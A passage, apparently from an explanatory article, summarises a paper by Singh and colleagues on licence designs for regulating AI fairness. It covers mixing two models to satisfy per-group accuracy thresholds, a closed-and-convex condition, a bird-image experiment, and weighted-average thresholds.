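| Each request goes to A or B at random | 80% | 80% | Yes |

Singh and colleagues regard mixing as a way round the law, since neither model has improved. A legislature might accept mixing, because both groups now get the accuracy it asked for. On either view, if a licence pays according to the result of one request, the regulator must either let a non-compliant developer profit or keep a compliant one out. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's, so if neither model's expected earnings cover the fee, the mixture's don't either, although it complies.

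The paper proves that a design can meet both conditions perfectly only if the set of non-compliant products is *closed*, meaning it includes its own boundary, and *convex*, meaning any mixture of non-compliant products is also non-compliant. A checklist of separate thresholds usually fails this requirement.

Checklists can still be useful. A test with 1,000 men and 1,000 women would almost always fail both models and pass the mixture, because it measures each group's accuracy directly. Problems would remain mainly for products very close to a threshold.

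In an experiment with photographs of birds, the researchers compared a model that often relied on the background with one trained to depend on it less. The second model's licence rose to the maximum of 250, while the first never recovered its fee of 15. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the regulator's description of non-compliance was based on the first model, and a real regulator would seldom know in advance how a product would fail.

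Singh and colleagues suggest that regulators could replace separate thresholds with a weighted average, which satisfies the theorem. With equal weights, models A and B both average 80 per cent and would pass a 75 per cent threshold, even though A is wrong about three women in ten. The average is easier to enforce, but it no longer protects each group. A standards committee that made this substitution for technical reasons would be changing the right itself, and that decision belongs to the legislature.
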